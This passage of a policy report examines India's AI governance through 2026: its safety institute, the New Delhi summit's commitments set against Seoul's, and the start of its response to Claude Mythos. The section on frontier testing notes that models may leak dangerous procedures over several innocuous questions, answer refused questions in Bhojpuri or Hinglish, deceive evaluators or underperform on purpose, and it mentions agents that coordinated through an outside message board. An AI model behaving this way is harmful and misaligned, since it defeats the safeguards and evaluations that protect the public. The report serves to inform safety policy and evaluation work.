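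There is a good argument for this, since regulators have limited staff and can use evidence to decide where to direct them. Foreign frameworks can also miss local problems. The committee's example was AI that reads medical scans, which people could misuse to learn the sex of a foetus and have an unlawful sex-selective abortion. MeitY's quick retreat from the March 2024 advisory is another reason for care.

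The objection is that evidence of harm comes too late for catastrophic risks, which leave no room for trial and error. A long period without a catastrophe would not show that the risk was low, particularly while models were becoming more capable. The first harm might also occur in another country, where an Indian database would not record it.

The committee could answer that it also recommended foresight research and said its frameworks should change as risks do. It cited *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, in which Ravindran and Geetha Raju asked whether incident reporting could identify unforeseen risks in advance, so the designers were aware of the problem. For foetal scans, the committee recommended a review of the law because the misuse was foreseeable, without waiting for evidence of harm.

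The same reasoning supports earlier action on frontier models. Laboratory tests, near misses and incidents abroad are all evidence that a government can obtain before anyone in India is hurt, so India could act early without regulating on speculation. The objection is to treating harm within India as the main evidence for every kind of risk, as much of the Guidelines seems to do.

### What the government had carried out by late 2026

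The clearest progress was on institutions. The committee had proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries, and MeitY created a version of it on 13 April 2026 through a memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the group partly to the government's Economic Survey, which had called for a body to align AI use with labour market conditions. The group's longer name reflects this second source.

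The IT minister chairs the group, although the committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. The Adviser is now an ordinary member, alongside the Chief Economic Adviser, several senior civil servants and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The home and foreign ministries are absent, though the committee had proposed both. The sector regulators, including the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board, are also absent, even though the policy depends on them for enforcement. Their omission raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

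Most of the group's tasks, including the study of emerging risks and gaps in regulation, come almost word for word from the committee's proposal. That study would cover loss of control, but the memorandum does not name it. The new tasks concern jobs and the economy. The group must sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" according to the available data, skills, laws and capacity to help workers adjust. These criteria do not include danger, so a hazardous system could in principle qualify for deployment if it met them.

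MeitY also set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee that the Guidelines had proposed. The committee advises the group on policy design, regulation and India's position in international forums, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). According to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework*, MeitY's secretary chairs the committee, and its members include Ravindran, another professor and representatives of three industry associations. Its duties include briefing the group on new AI capabilities, which gives it a reason to follow frontier models. Tech Observer named no member from law enforcement or a national security agency, although the Guidelines had recommended expertise in that field.

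Officials soon expected the group to go further than the Guidelines. In late April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would probably push for a single legal framework for AI companies that offer services in India, including developers of language models. In March, a parliamentary committee had already asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI (PRS Legislative Research, *Standing Committee Report Summary*).

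India issued binding rules on deepfakes in February 2026, before the group existed, but progress on the incident database was slower. Askwiki's *Tech Ticker* (2026), a blog post, reported in January that the Principal Scientific Adviser's office was recommending a national database, and the government still listed one as a medium-term goal in its February summary. By early December, there was no public sign that it was operating. Without it, the government lacks the national record of harm that the committee wanted to base its risk assessment on.

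## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and what it can test

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, nine months before the Guidelines appeared. The institute is more a network of research teams than a laboratory, and most of the projects linked to it deal with bias, privacy and deepfakes. India has plenty of computing power for testing frontier models, but it is weaker in specialists and in access to the models. MeitY's main documents on the institute mention no agreement with any developer to test a model before release.

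### A small centre with partner teams

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (₹104 billion). The institute falls under Safe and Trusted AI, one of the Mission's seven pillars. Others cover computing power, datasets and finance for start-ups.

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model for the institute, with universities, research bodies and companies joining a central hub and taking on projects. Their research was to use Indian datasets and reflect India's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the model "virtual".

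In May 2025 IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the Mission, invited organisations to become partners of the institute, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Each partner would set up a "cell", and the institute would give the cells work that matched their expertise. Applicants had to have the necessary infrastructure already. Relying on partners is a cheap way to reach many researchers quickly, but it limits the institute to what its chosen partners can do. The Guidelines, published four months after the deadline, do not name any partners.

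IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks: research on tools and benchmarks, Indian frameworks for AI governance, training, and preparing India for "next-generation AI systems". Only the last appears to concern frontier models, and the call for partners does not explain what that task involves.

### Ten functions and no power to demand a model

In the Guidelines, MeitY made the institute the main body for guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. It should "test and evaluate AI systems for risks" and advise policymakers and companies. The document then lists ten functions:

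- coordinating with regulators and other agencies on safety
- analysing emerging risks and gaps in regulation
- drafting standards, metrics and testing frameworks
- advising companies on voluntary measures
- forecasting AI's effects on areas such as privacy, labour and competition
- promoting tools for explaining AI decisions and testing fairness
- forming partnerships with companies to build tools, including for law enforcement
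- running training programmes
- representing India in international forums
- supplying the AI Governance Group and its expert committee with risk assessments

The list of ten duties includes designing tests for models but not running them, and the annexures add no others. A small staff responsible for all ten could easily spend its time on drafting, training and diplomacy, which have more regular deadlines than research.

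MeitY's secretary wrote in the foreword that the institute already provides the expertise for safety testing. But the committee recommended giving it "adequate resources", which suggests it was not yet fully equipped in November 2025.

The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The Guidelines class it as an advisory body. In December 2024 the opposition MP Derek O'Brien had asked whether the government saw the institute as "an advisor and not a regulator". The junior IT minister's reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), did not answer the question. It said the government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operation, but did not report their views on its powers. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, also drew on talks with industry and government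 to offer what he called "loose thoughts" on the institute's design.

Separating testing from enforcement has advantages. A company may be more candid with a scientist who cannot fine it, and a new institute can admit that a test is unreliable without undermining a legal decision. But a developer can then refuse to cooperate without breaking any rule.

### The projects and the risks they address

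MeitY has announced 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. It chose the first eight before the institute existed, so they show the priorities the institute inherited. The other five came from more than 400 proposals, according to MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025).

| Risk | Project | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment harm: bias | Synthetic data and methods to reduce bias in training | IIT Roorkee |
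| Deployment harm: bias | Less biased medical systems | NIT Raipur |
| Deployment harm: bias | Fairness tests and certification | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| Deployment harm: bias | Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
| Deployment harm: privacy | Learning from distributed data despite attacks | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
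| Deployment harm: opaque decisions | Explainable analysis of human activity in crowds | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| Deployment harm: opaque decisions | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms with citizens | Civic Data Labs |
| Deployment harm: several kinds | Track-LLM, on gaps in testing how people use language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
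| Deployment harm: deepfakes | Saakshya, a detection system | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Deployment harm: deepfakes | AI Vishleshak, for video, audio and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services |
| Deployment harm: deepfakes | Real-time detection of fake voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| Possible use against frontier risk | Machine unlearning in generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
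| Possible use against frontier risk | Anvil, a tool for penetration testing of language models | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

Eleven of the projects concern deployment harms. The other two could be useful for frontier safety, though MeitY did not present them that way. One, at IIT Jodhpur, aims to remove selected knowledge or behaviour from trained open-source models without damaging their general performance. This technique, called machine unlearning, could in principle remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious. The other, Anvil, is for penetration testing, which is close to the red-teaming that frontier laboratories do on their own models' safeguards.

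None of the project descriptions mentions biological or chemical weapons, hacking by AI models, or loss of control. The second call for proposals included risk assessment and management as a theme, but none of the five winners was selected under it. The call opened in December 2024, and MeitY announced the results ten months later, in October 2025. That pace is tolerable for research on fairness but far too slow for testing a model that is about to be released.

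### Money, staff and published results

The government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) in December 2024 that it had allotted ₹20.46 crore of the Mission's five-year budget to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. This was roughly £2 million at the time, or about 0.2 percent of the total budget. The money has to cover the whole pillar, and the government did not give a separate figure for the institute.

It is also unclear how much of the allotted money has reached safety research. The Mission as a whole spent only ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government cut its estimate for the following year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. The website veda.ng reports that a parliamentary answer in February 2026 repeated each pillar's allotment but did not include its spending.

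The announcement, the call for partners and the Guidelines do not state how many staff the institute has or cite any model evaluation it has done. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the institute's work in general terms, as building safety, security and trust among different groups. Before the February 2026 summit, the Atlantic Council noted that the institute was "notably absent so far" from the agenda, even though safe and trusted AI was one of the themes.

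The institute's international position is also uncertain. The Guidelines call for it to represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes, but do not say that India has joined. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* described it as part of the network and expressed hope that it would speak for developing countries there. That description was premature because India did not sign the Seoul text that laid the network's foundations.

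### How to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers first divide the work into stages and identify those where an amateur would usually fail. For each stage, they write tasks, often using a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one, and measure how well experts and novices do without AI.

Then they try to get the best possible performance from the model by rewording questions, giving it software tools, letting it make several attempts and sometimes training it further. A poor result means little if the testers tried less hard than an attacker would. Finally, they compare the results with the human scores to judge how much the model helps, and check separately whether its safeguards stop an ordinary user from getting that help.

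In November 2026, Anthropic called for expert review and for tests that run over several exchanges, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). A model may refuse a direct request for a dangerous procedure but reveal it piece by piece over a series of innocent-looking questions.

This work requires access, computing power, specialists and secure facilities.

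Testing the public version of a chatbot doesn't reliably show what the model can do, because the chatbot refuses some requests that the model is able to fulfill. Testers need a version without those refusals, preferably records of the model's reasoning, and enough time before release for the developer to act on the findings. Testers can do much of this testing on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but only after its release.

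If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer supplies most of the computing power. Testers need their own processors to run open-weight models, train them further, and run many AI agents at once.

The institute's testing team needs biologists, chemists and hackers as well as people who can build the tests, because a machine-learning engineer cannot tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. It also needs researchers who study deception since, as the Atlantic Council warned, a model that can deceive its evaluators may evade a national testing regime.

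Testers need secure facilities to protect unreleased models from thieves, keep dangerous results secret and contain the models themselves. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together through an outside message board, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). An ordinary university network would therefore be a bad place to repeat that test.

### The comparison with Britain

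Britain's institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is a useful comparison because it has no regulatory powers either. It worked on frontier risk and had a large budget from the start.

| Requirement | India | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No agreement with a developer mentioned in the institute's founding documents or the Guidelines | Voluntary access; five models tested by June 2024, and a joint test with the American institute of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its upgraded version came out that October |
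| Computing power | More than 38,000 subsidised processors in the Mission's pool, with no stated share for the institute | Priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,400 processors |
| Specialists | Partner cells with varied expertise; no staff figure in the same documents | More than 100 technical staff by 2025, by the institute's own account |
| Secure facilities | A secure cluster of 3,000 processors under construction in August 2025, with no stated role for the institute | Cooperation with the government's defence laboratory and cyber security agency |

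Computing power is India's smallest obstacle to testing. India's processors are of different types, and start-ups and researchers share them, so the raw totals are not a fair comparison. But the institute would need only a small part of the pool. In the January 2025 tender, the lowest bid for a server with eight Nvidia H100 SXM processors was ₹1,360 an hour before any subsidy. At that price, the safety pillar's five-year allotment would cover the rent of one such server for about 17 years, or a hundred of them for two months.

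That would pay for a useful programme of tests on open-weight models, but not for the people to design and run them. The British institute says its funding is £66 million a year, more than 30 times India's five-year allotment for the entire pillar. Specialists are expensive, especially those frontier laboratories also want to hire. India could reduce the cost by borrowing experts from CERT-In, its medical research institutes and its defence laboratories. The hub-and-spoke model would suit this well, because the institute could open a cell wherever the experts already work.

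This structure is less suitable for secret work. A developer that agreed to share an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could use it and where, and each additional cell would give someone another place to steal it from. The planned secure cluster could solve part of this problem. MeitY has described it as a facility for "sovereign and strategic applications", which is broad enough to include safety testing.

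Access to unreleased models is harder to get. Britain's institute has tested such models without a legal right to them, so India's lack of regulatory powers does not by itself explain why its institute lacks access. Developers that cooperate with Britain get expert findings they can use and some assurance of confidentiality. The Indian institute could more easily ask for the same arrangement if it first published good evaluations of models already available.

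### The argument that India still needs an institute

The Hindustan Times published an opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), on 1 October 2026, twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement. It defined such institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. It warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world and India will "inherit their answers".

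The headline is wrong if it means that India has no AI safety institute on paper. But the article's definition requires an institute to test models, and the public documents show only that India's institute supports research projects and has a mandate to test. It could become the institute the article called for if it had a permanent technical team and published results.

Other Indian writers made similar points as concern about frontier models grew, even when they disagreed about regulation. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) argued that India should build stronger AI evaluation. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), published in September, called for independent checks on AI systems. Its co-author Balaraman Ravindran had chaired the Guidelines committee. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who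 runs the company TalentiFi-X and opposes a blanket AI law, told Business Standard that India needs the ability to test systems independently more than it needs another set of principles.

### Whether work on Indian languages and bias helps

Indian languages and social bias are a sensible place for the institute to begin. Foreign developers know less about caste, regional accents and religious slurs in India than Indian researchers do, and they have less reason to test for them. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, argued in the same article that India needs such tests because it uses foreign models. If a model gives worse farming advice to women, or misunderstands a patient's dialect, a British institute is unlikely to discover it. The harm is already happening, and many of these tests require no secret information or special access.

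Other bodies can also do this work. In August 2026, AI4Bharat (a research group at IIT Madras) and Josh Talks AI launched a platform that evaluates AI in Indian conditions. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform covers speech, language models, document processing, safety and Indian legal reasoning. If universities and companies can supply these evaluations, the institute has more reason to spend its limited money on tests that only a government body is likely to arrange.

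Frontier evaluators need some of the same skills as researchers who measure bias. Both must write large sets of test questions, recruit and check human raters, and distinguish a real difference from chance. A team that has built a reliable test in twelve languages has also learned to run models at scale.

But bias tests and tests for dangerous abilities measure different things. A bias test usually measures a pattern across many ordinary answers, such as whether a model rates equally qualified applicants differently by caste. A test for dangerous abilities measures the most a model can do when a skilled person pushes it, and one success in a hundred attempts may be enough to matter. Experience with bias testing does not teach a team how to get a model to find a software flaw, or how to recognise that it is deliberately underperforming. Experience with deepfake detection is even less useful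 here, because a detector examines a finished image or recording and reveals little about the abilities of the model that made it.

The best overlap is in testing safeguards. A model that refuses to help with a chemical weapon in English may answer the same question in Bhojpuri, or in the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type. An attacker anywhere could exploit that flaw with a translation tool. Indian teams are well placed to find such flaws, and they could start with public versions of foreign models and a modest budget. They would still need a chemist to judge whether the model's answers would work, and secure storage for any that would.

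## The 2026 AI Impact Summit and its frontier AI commitments

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the word "safety", and leading AI companies made two voluntary commitments, on usage data and on testing in more languages. Neither the declaration nor the commitments address the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul. The companies' 2024 promises on those risks remained in place, but the summit did not strengthen them or extend them to Indian developers.

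### People, Planet and Progress

TIME noted that governments originally used these summits to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. India, the first host from the developing world, chose a wider purpose. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme with one "mantra", impact, and three themes, or sutras: People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, called chakras, covered human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

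Under People, delegates discussed AI literacy, changes in work, and languages that current models handle badly. Planet was mainly about AI's energy use. Progress covered access to processors, datasets and open-source models, which countries need if they are to build AI rather than only buy it. Earlier summits had concentrated on how to develop and govern the most capable models. India wanted to discuss how to use existing models in farming, health care, schools and government offices.

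One of the seven working groups covered safety, and its stated aims were transparency, reliability and public trust. In his opening speech, Vaishnaw called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for an approach centred on human safety and dignity. The account of the speech in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) mentions no specific danger.

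*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that side events at the summit often covered catastrophic risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that political and industry leaders largely left these subjects out of their public discussions. The Asia Group (2026), another advisory firm, reports that fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to do safety research suited to developing countries.

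### What the declaration contains on security and risk

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has a short passage on each of the seven themes. The passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long.

The signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI the foundation for public trust and social and economic benefits. They note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also mention the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools.

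The phrase about deeper understanding is a subordinate clause, and the signatories did not assign the work to anyone or set a date for it. They also did not define "security aspects". The term could mean protecting AI systems from hackers or protecting the public from AI. Britain and the United States had reorganised their safety institutes in 2025 to focus more on national security, including cyberattacks and biological threats, so some signatories may have understood "security" to cover weapons. Loss of control is harder to count as a security issue, because it can happen without an attacker.

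The declaration also omits the words "risk", "frontier" and "human rights". It does not mention the two severe risks named at Seoul, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. Nor does it mention pre-release evaluation or thresholds for dangerous models. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) described the declaration as cautious on dangers ranging from misinformation to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration names none of these.

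Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris in 2025 and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, but the drop in Paris shows that governments were already moving away from the subject a year before India's summit.

India was only partly responsible for the final wording. The working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which negotiators renamed the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group thought outside pressure had softened parts of the declaration but did not specify where the pressure came from. However, Singh and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the summit, acknowledge that India did not push for the declaration to mention safety.

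Under either name, the commons is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can use and adapt. This would help a small institute that wants to test a hospital chatbot in Tamil. It would work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because detailed questions about pathogens could help an attacker, and a developer could train its model to do well on any test it had already seen. Evaluators usually keep such material private, so the commons would have to restrict access to it or leave it out.

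The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The signatories only "take note of" several of the summit's products, including a charter on access to AI, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. Governments could therefore sign the declaration and ignore the rest. The EU reportedly endorsed the declaration but withheld support from some initiatives that it thought duplicated the UN's work.

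The declaration does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the scientific evidence that began after the Bletchley summit. Officials may have read the report while drafting, but the text contains no evidence that they used it. The closest link is with the companies' commitment on languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's finding that AI progress is "jagged" and that systems perform especially unevenly outside English, but credits the commitment to years of work by language researchers, academics and campaigners, not to the report.

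### How many governments endorsed it

India delayed the declaration's release by a day, to 21 February, to collect more signatures. Vaishnaw had expected at least 70. That evening News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported signatures from 88 countries and international organisations.

More endorsements followed. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported 91 in its late-March issue, and by 31 May the foreign ministry's list had reached 92. The 92 endorsers were 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

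The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which rarely sign the same document on technology. Twelve African countries signed, but Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, did not.

### The two commitments on usage and languages

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies made two promises.

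Under the first commitment, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026), they can publish the statistics themselves or through international collaborations. The findings are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expected companies to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

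The second commitment is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Each company can still choose its own tools and methods.

Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. The term "frontier" overstates the capabilities of the Indian signatories. Sarvam's largest model at the summit had 105 billion parameters and supported 22 Indian languages. That made it useful, but it doesn't show that Sarvam had caught up with OpenAI.

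The first promise, on usage statistics, is not a safety commitment, although Fortune (2026) introduced the two promises as "a pair of safety commitments". Usage statistics can show that many accountants have begun to use a chatbot, which is useful to a labour ministry. They are unlikely to reveal the one user in ten million who is trying to make a nerve agent, because aggregation is meant to hide individuals. A developer's own misuse team could look for that person, but the companies did not promise to share the team's findings.

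The language commitment could do more for safety if companies used it to check that their safeguards also work in Indian languages. DGA Group interpreted it as extending safety testing to more languages, but the official summary that IANS reported is about whether systems are effective across languages and cultures. A company could meet the commitment by checking that its chatbot gives good farming advice in Marathi, without testing whether anyone can get it to help with a weapon.

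### How they compare with the companies' promises at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments secured from 16 companies in May 2024, dealt directly with severe risks. A company that follows them decides in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, for example a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. It then tests its models to see how close they are to that threshold and adds safeguards if they are near it. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

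| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Effects on work; weak performance in neglected languages |
| Testing | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Tests of effectiveness across languages, cultures and uses |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets them and monitors how close its models are | No equivalent |
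| Halting development | Required if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No equivalent |
| Theft of models | Investment in protecting unreleased model weights | No equivalent |
| Publication | A safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Aggregated usage findings, due by the 2027 summit |
| Role of governments | Home governments may advise on thresholds and receive confidential details | Governments may help develop datasets and benchmarks |
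| Penalty for breach | None | None |

The Seoul commitments also have serious weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and companies may change their approach if they explain why. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments but thought regulation would have to accompany them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

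Compliance has also been patchy. Four more companies had joined by February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, found that twelve companies had published safety policies, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not done so at the time.

Still, if a developer publishes a threshold for abilities it will not release, and tests later find such an ability in a released model, journalists and officials can identify the broken promise. The New Delhi commitments provide no such check, because a company could meet both in full while releasing a model capable of helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

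All seven foreign companies that The Asia Group named had already signed the Seoul commitments, and the New Delhi commitments did not cancel them. In July 2026 Anthropic still cited the Seoul commitments in its public account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The criticism that India's summit replaced risk thresholds with language tests therefore overstates the change in what companies have promised. Governments and companies in New Delhi left the thresholds unchanged while models were becoming much more capable.

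India had two fairly modest ways to build on the Seoul commitments, and one was to bring in its own developers. None of the twenty Seoul signatories is Indian. According to DGA Group, Sarvam intends to build models that rival the world's best. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold would barely constrain Sarvam today, because its models are probably far below one, and the promise would already be in place if they came closer.

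The other was to improve India's access to information. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should share sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI and Anthropic can satisfy this part by talking to US officials, and India has no special claim to the details despite its huge number of users. Indian officials could have asked companies to brief the governments of their largest markets as well. The language commitment gives Indian institutions a role in testing, but not in judging severe risk.

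### The case for a broader summit

Supporters of the summit argue that safety meetings among a few rich countries and AI companies left out most of the people AI will affect. Singh and colleagues warn that rules made in such meetings could entrench the companies and countries that already dominate AI. They think wider access and development merit international cooperation in their own right, without waiting until governments have dealt with safety. Their employer, Carnegie India, took part in the process they were assessing by advising one of the summit's working groups.

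Tino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment and has attended all four summits, made a similar point. In New Delhi he heard people discuss crop yields, public services and what AI would mean for their jobs and families. He considered these discussions a necessary part of building a safety agenda with wider support, not a dilution of it. His argument has some merit, because a health minister who has never used a chatbot, and has no officials who understand one, is unlikely to contribute much to a negotiation on dangerous capabilities.

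The number of endorsements partly supports the argument. It rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and 90 for New Delhi, so much of the growth came before India's summit. The New Delhi declaration is also easy to sign because it requires nothing of its signatories. Signing it did not mean accepting any view about catastrophic risk, since the declaration does not contain one.

Supporters also point out that the United States and Britain signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign in Paris. Britain had objected that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration contains little on either subject, so it is hard to see how it met those objections.

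The American signature is easier to explain, because the declaration creates no global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The United States also concluded separate agreements with India. Brookings (2026) took the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal international structures. If so, that is useful to know, because most frontier developers are American. The US position also suggests that Washington might not have signed a declaration that included thresholds or mandatory testing.

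### What safety researchers and rights groups objected to

Critics from both camps complained that the summit's promises were voluntary, but they wanted protection from different things.

The safety researchers' main concern was that governments had stopped discussing the largest dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that what mattered most was having any commitments at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding laws that would stop companies from imposing unacceptable risks on the public. According to DGA Group, members of the safety community were concerned that the United States refused to prioritise the issue, and they had begun to look beyond the summits. One alternative was the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's meeting in Paris the following week.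 Russell leads the association, and its board includes the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises" and saw the American endorsement as proof that the industry approved of the agenda. The endorsement suggests that the declaration places no burden on American companies, but it does not show that those companies shaped the text.

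Bhatia and colleagues, specialists in digital rights and language technology, called the summit's language commitment a massive step forward but worried that it could turn into box-checking. A health test merely translated from English into an Indian language, for instance, may leave out questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in the West. They wanted local experts to help design the tests, independent researchers to run some of them without legal threats from companies, and developers to publish the results in detail.

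India's summit gave the rights groups a partial success on languages, but the safety researchers got no new promise on catastrophic risk. A government could satisfy either group and do almost nothing for the other. A binding limit on models that help make pathogens would address much of Russell's concern but wouldn't help a woman who receives bad medical advice in her own language. Independent language tests would help her but might reveal nothing about a model's ability to escape human control.

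Both groups would benefit from outside evaluators with real access to models. An independent team needs legal protection and technical access whether it is testing a company's system for bias in Hindi or for dangerous abilities. The team testing for bias also needs freedom to publish. The New Delhi commitments don't guarantee any of these to either team.

### What has followed since February

Anthropic has published the clearest work on usage. By 23 July 2026 it had issued six editions of its Economic Index, which draws on millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use its Claude models at work, and it was releasing the underlying dataset. The first commitment describes this kind of evidence. But Anthropic started the series in February 2025, a year before the summit, so the series shows that the company can meet the commitment but doesn't show that the commitment changed its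 behaviour.

On languages, Anthropic announced at the time of the summit that it would develop locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI (whose software is used in Indian courtrooms). These partnerships could produce better tests for farming and legal work than Anthropic would write alone.

Other signatories have until the Geneva summit to publish their usage findings, so a company that publishes nothing in 2026 would not be breaking its commitment. The findings may be hard to compare because each company can decide what to count. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, has called for standardised monitoring, which would make comparison easier.

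The Trusted AI Commons had not opened to the public when DGA Group reviewed the summit in late February. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework for it, along with a guidance note on AI governance.

Some proposals for Geneva go further than anything agreed in New Delhi. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) looks to a UN dialogue on AI to decide whether the summit's principles become enforceable standards. Singh and colleagues doubt that the leading AI powers would accept a global watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. They suggest that Switzerland open talks on creating an international scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to evaluation tools. Such a body could give India expertise that its own safety institute lacks, though developers would still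 have to agree to hand over their unreleased models.

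## India's response to Claude Mythos and AI-enabled hacking

Less than seven weeks after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic limited access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. India was not on the list of countries with access, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

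Claude Mythos was the first frontier model that Indian ministers treated as a national risk. Within a month, the finance ministry, CERT-In and the securities regulator had issued warnings or instructions, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, then set a deadline. They addressed the possible victims of an attack, and none of their instructions applied to Anthropic.

### Instructions to banks and markets

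| Date in 2026 | Body | Instruction | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Finance ministry, with MeitY | Secure systems and customer data, hire the best available specialists, report suspicious activity immediately | Commercial banks |
| 26 April | CERT-In | High-severity advisory on defending against attacks that use frontier AI | General alert |
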